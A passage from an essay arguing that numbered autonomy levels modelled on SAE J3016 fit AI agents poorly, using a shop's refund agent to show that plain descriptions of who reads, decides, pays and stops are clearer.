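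Numbered levels can also make a maker give a clear answer, because J3016's levels are mutually exclusive and the maker has to choose one. Prose can be more ambiguous. For example, "a clerk has control of refunds" could mean that she approves each one or that she could switch the agent off if she happened to notice a problem. SAE International discourages the word "control" for this reason and prefers to state what each party does.

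However, J3016's numbers work because a driving system takes over the parts of the job in a fixed order, and agents need not do so. Handling a refund, for example, can involve four jobs: reading the case, deciding it, paying, and stopping safely if something fails. If either the agent or a person can do each job, there are 2⁴ = 16 ways to divide the work. A scale that hands the jobs to the agent one at a time, in that order, covers only five of them. The refund agent whose clerk approves every payment is among the other 11, because the agent does everything except decide. Cars have a few awkward combinations too. Some Level 2 cars brake to a stop if the driver shows no sign of supervising, and SAE International leaves that function outside the levels.

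The numbers also mean different things on different scales. At J3016's Level 4, nobody has to be ready to take over. At L4, the user approves consequential actions, and at A4, staff set the goals and deal with exceptions. A salesperson offering a "Level 4 agent" could mean any of these. Even for cars, where one committee maintains the definitions, suppliers invented "Level 2-Plus", which the committee does not define.

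The shop could instead describe its refund agent this way: "The agent pays refunds of up to £100 without approval. Staff answer its questions between 8 a.m. and 6 p.m. If nobody answers, it does not pay the refund." A clerk can learn her job from this description but not from "Level 4", and anyone who wanted the level number could work it out from the description.

A company can still reasonably use numbers to index such descriptions internally, provided that reviewers read the description before approving an agent. Between companies, the numbers are likely to mislead people until a standards body settles on one scale. That body would first have to decide whether the user of a refund agent is the customer or the shop.
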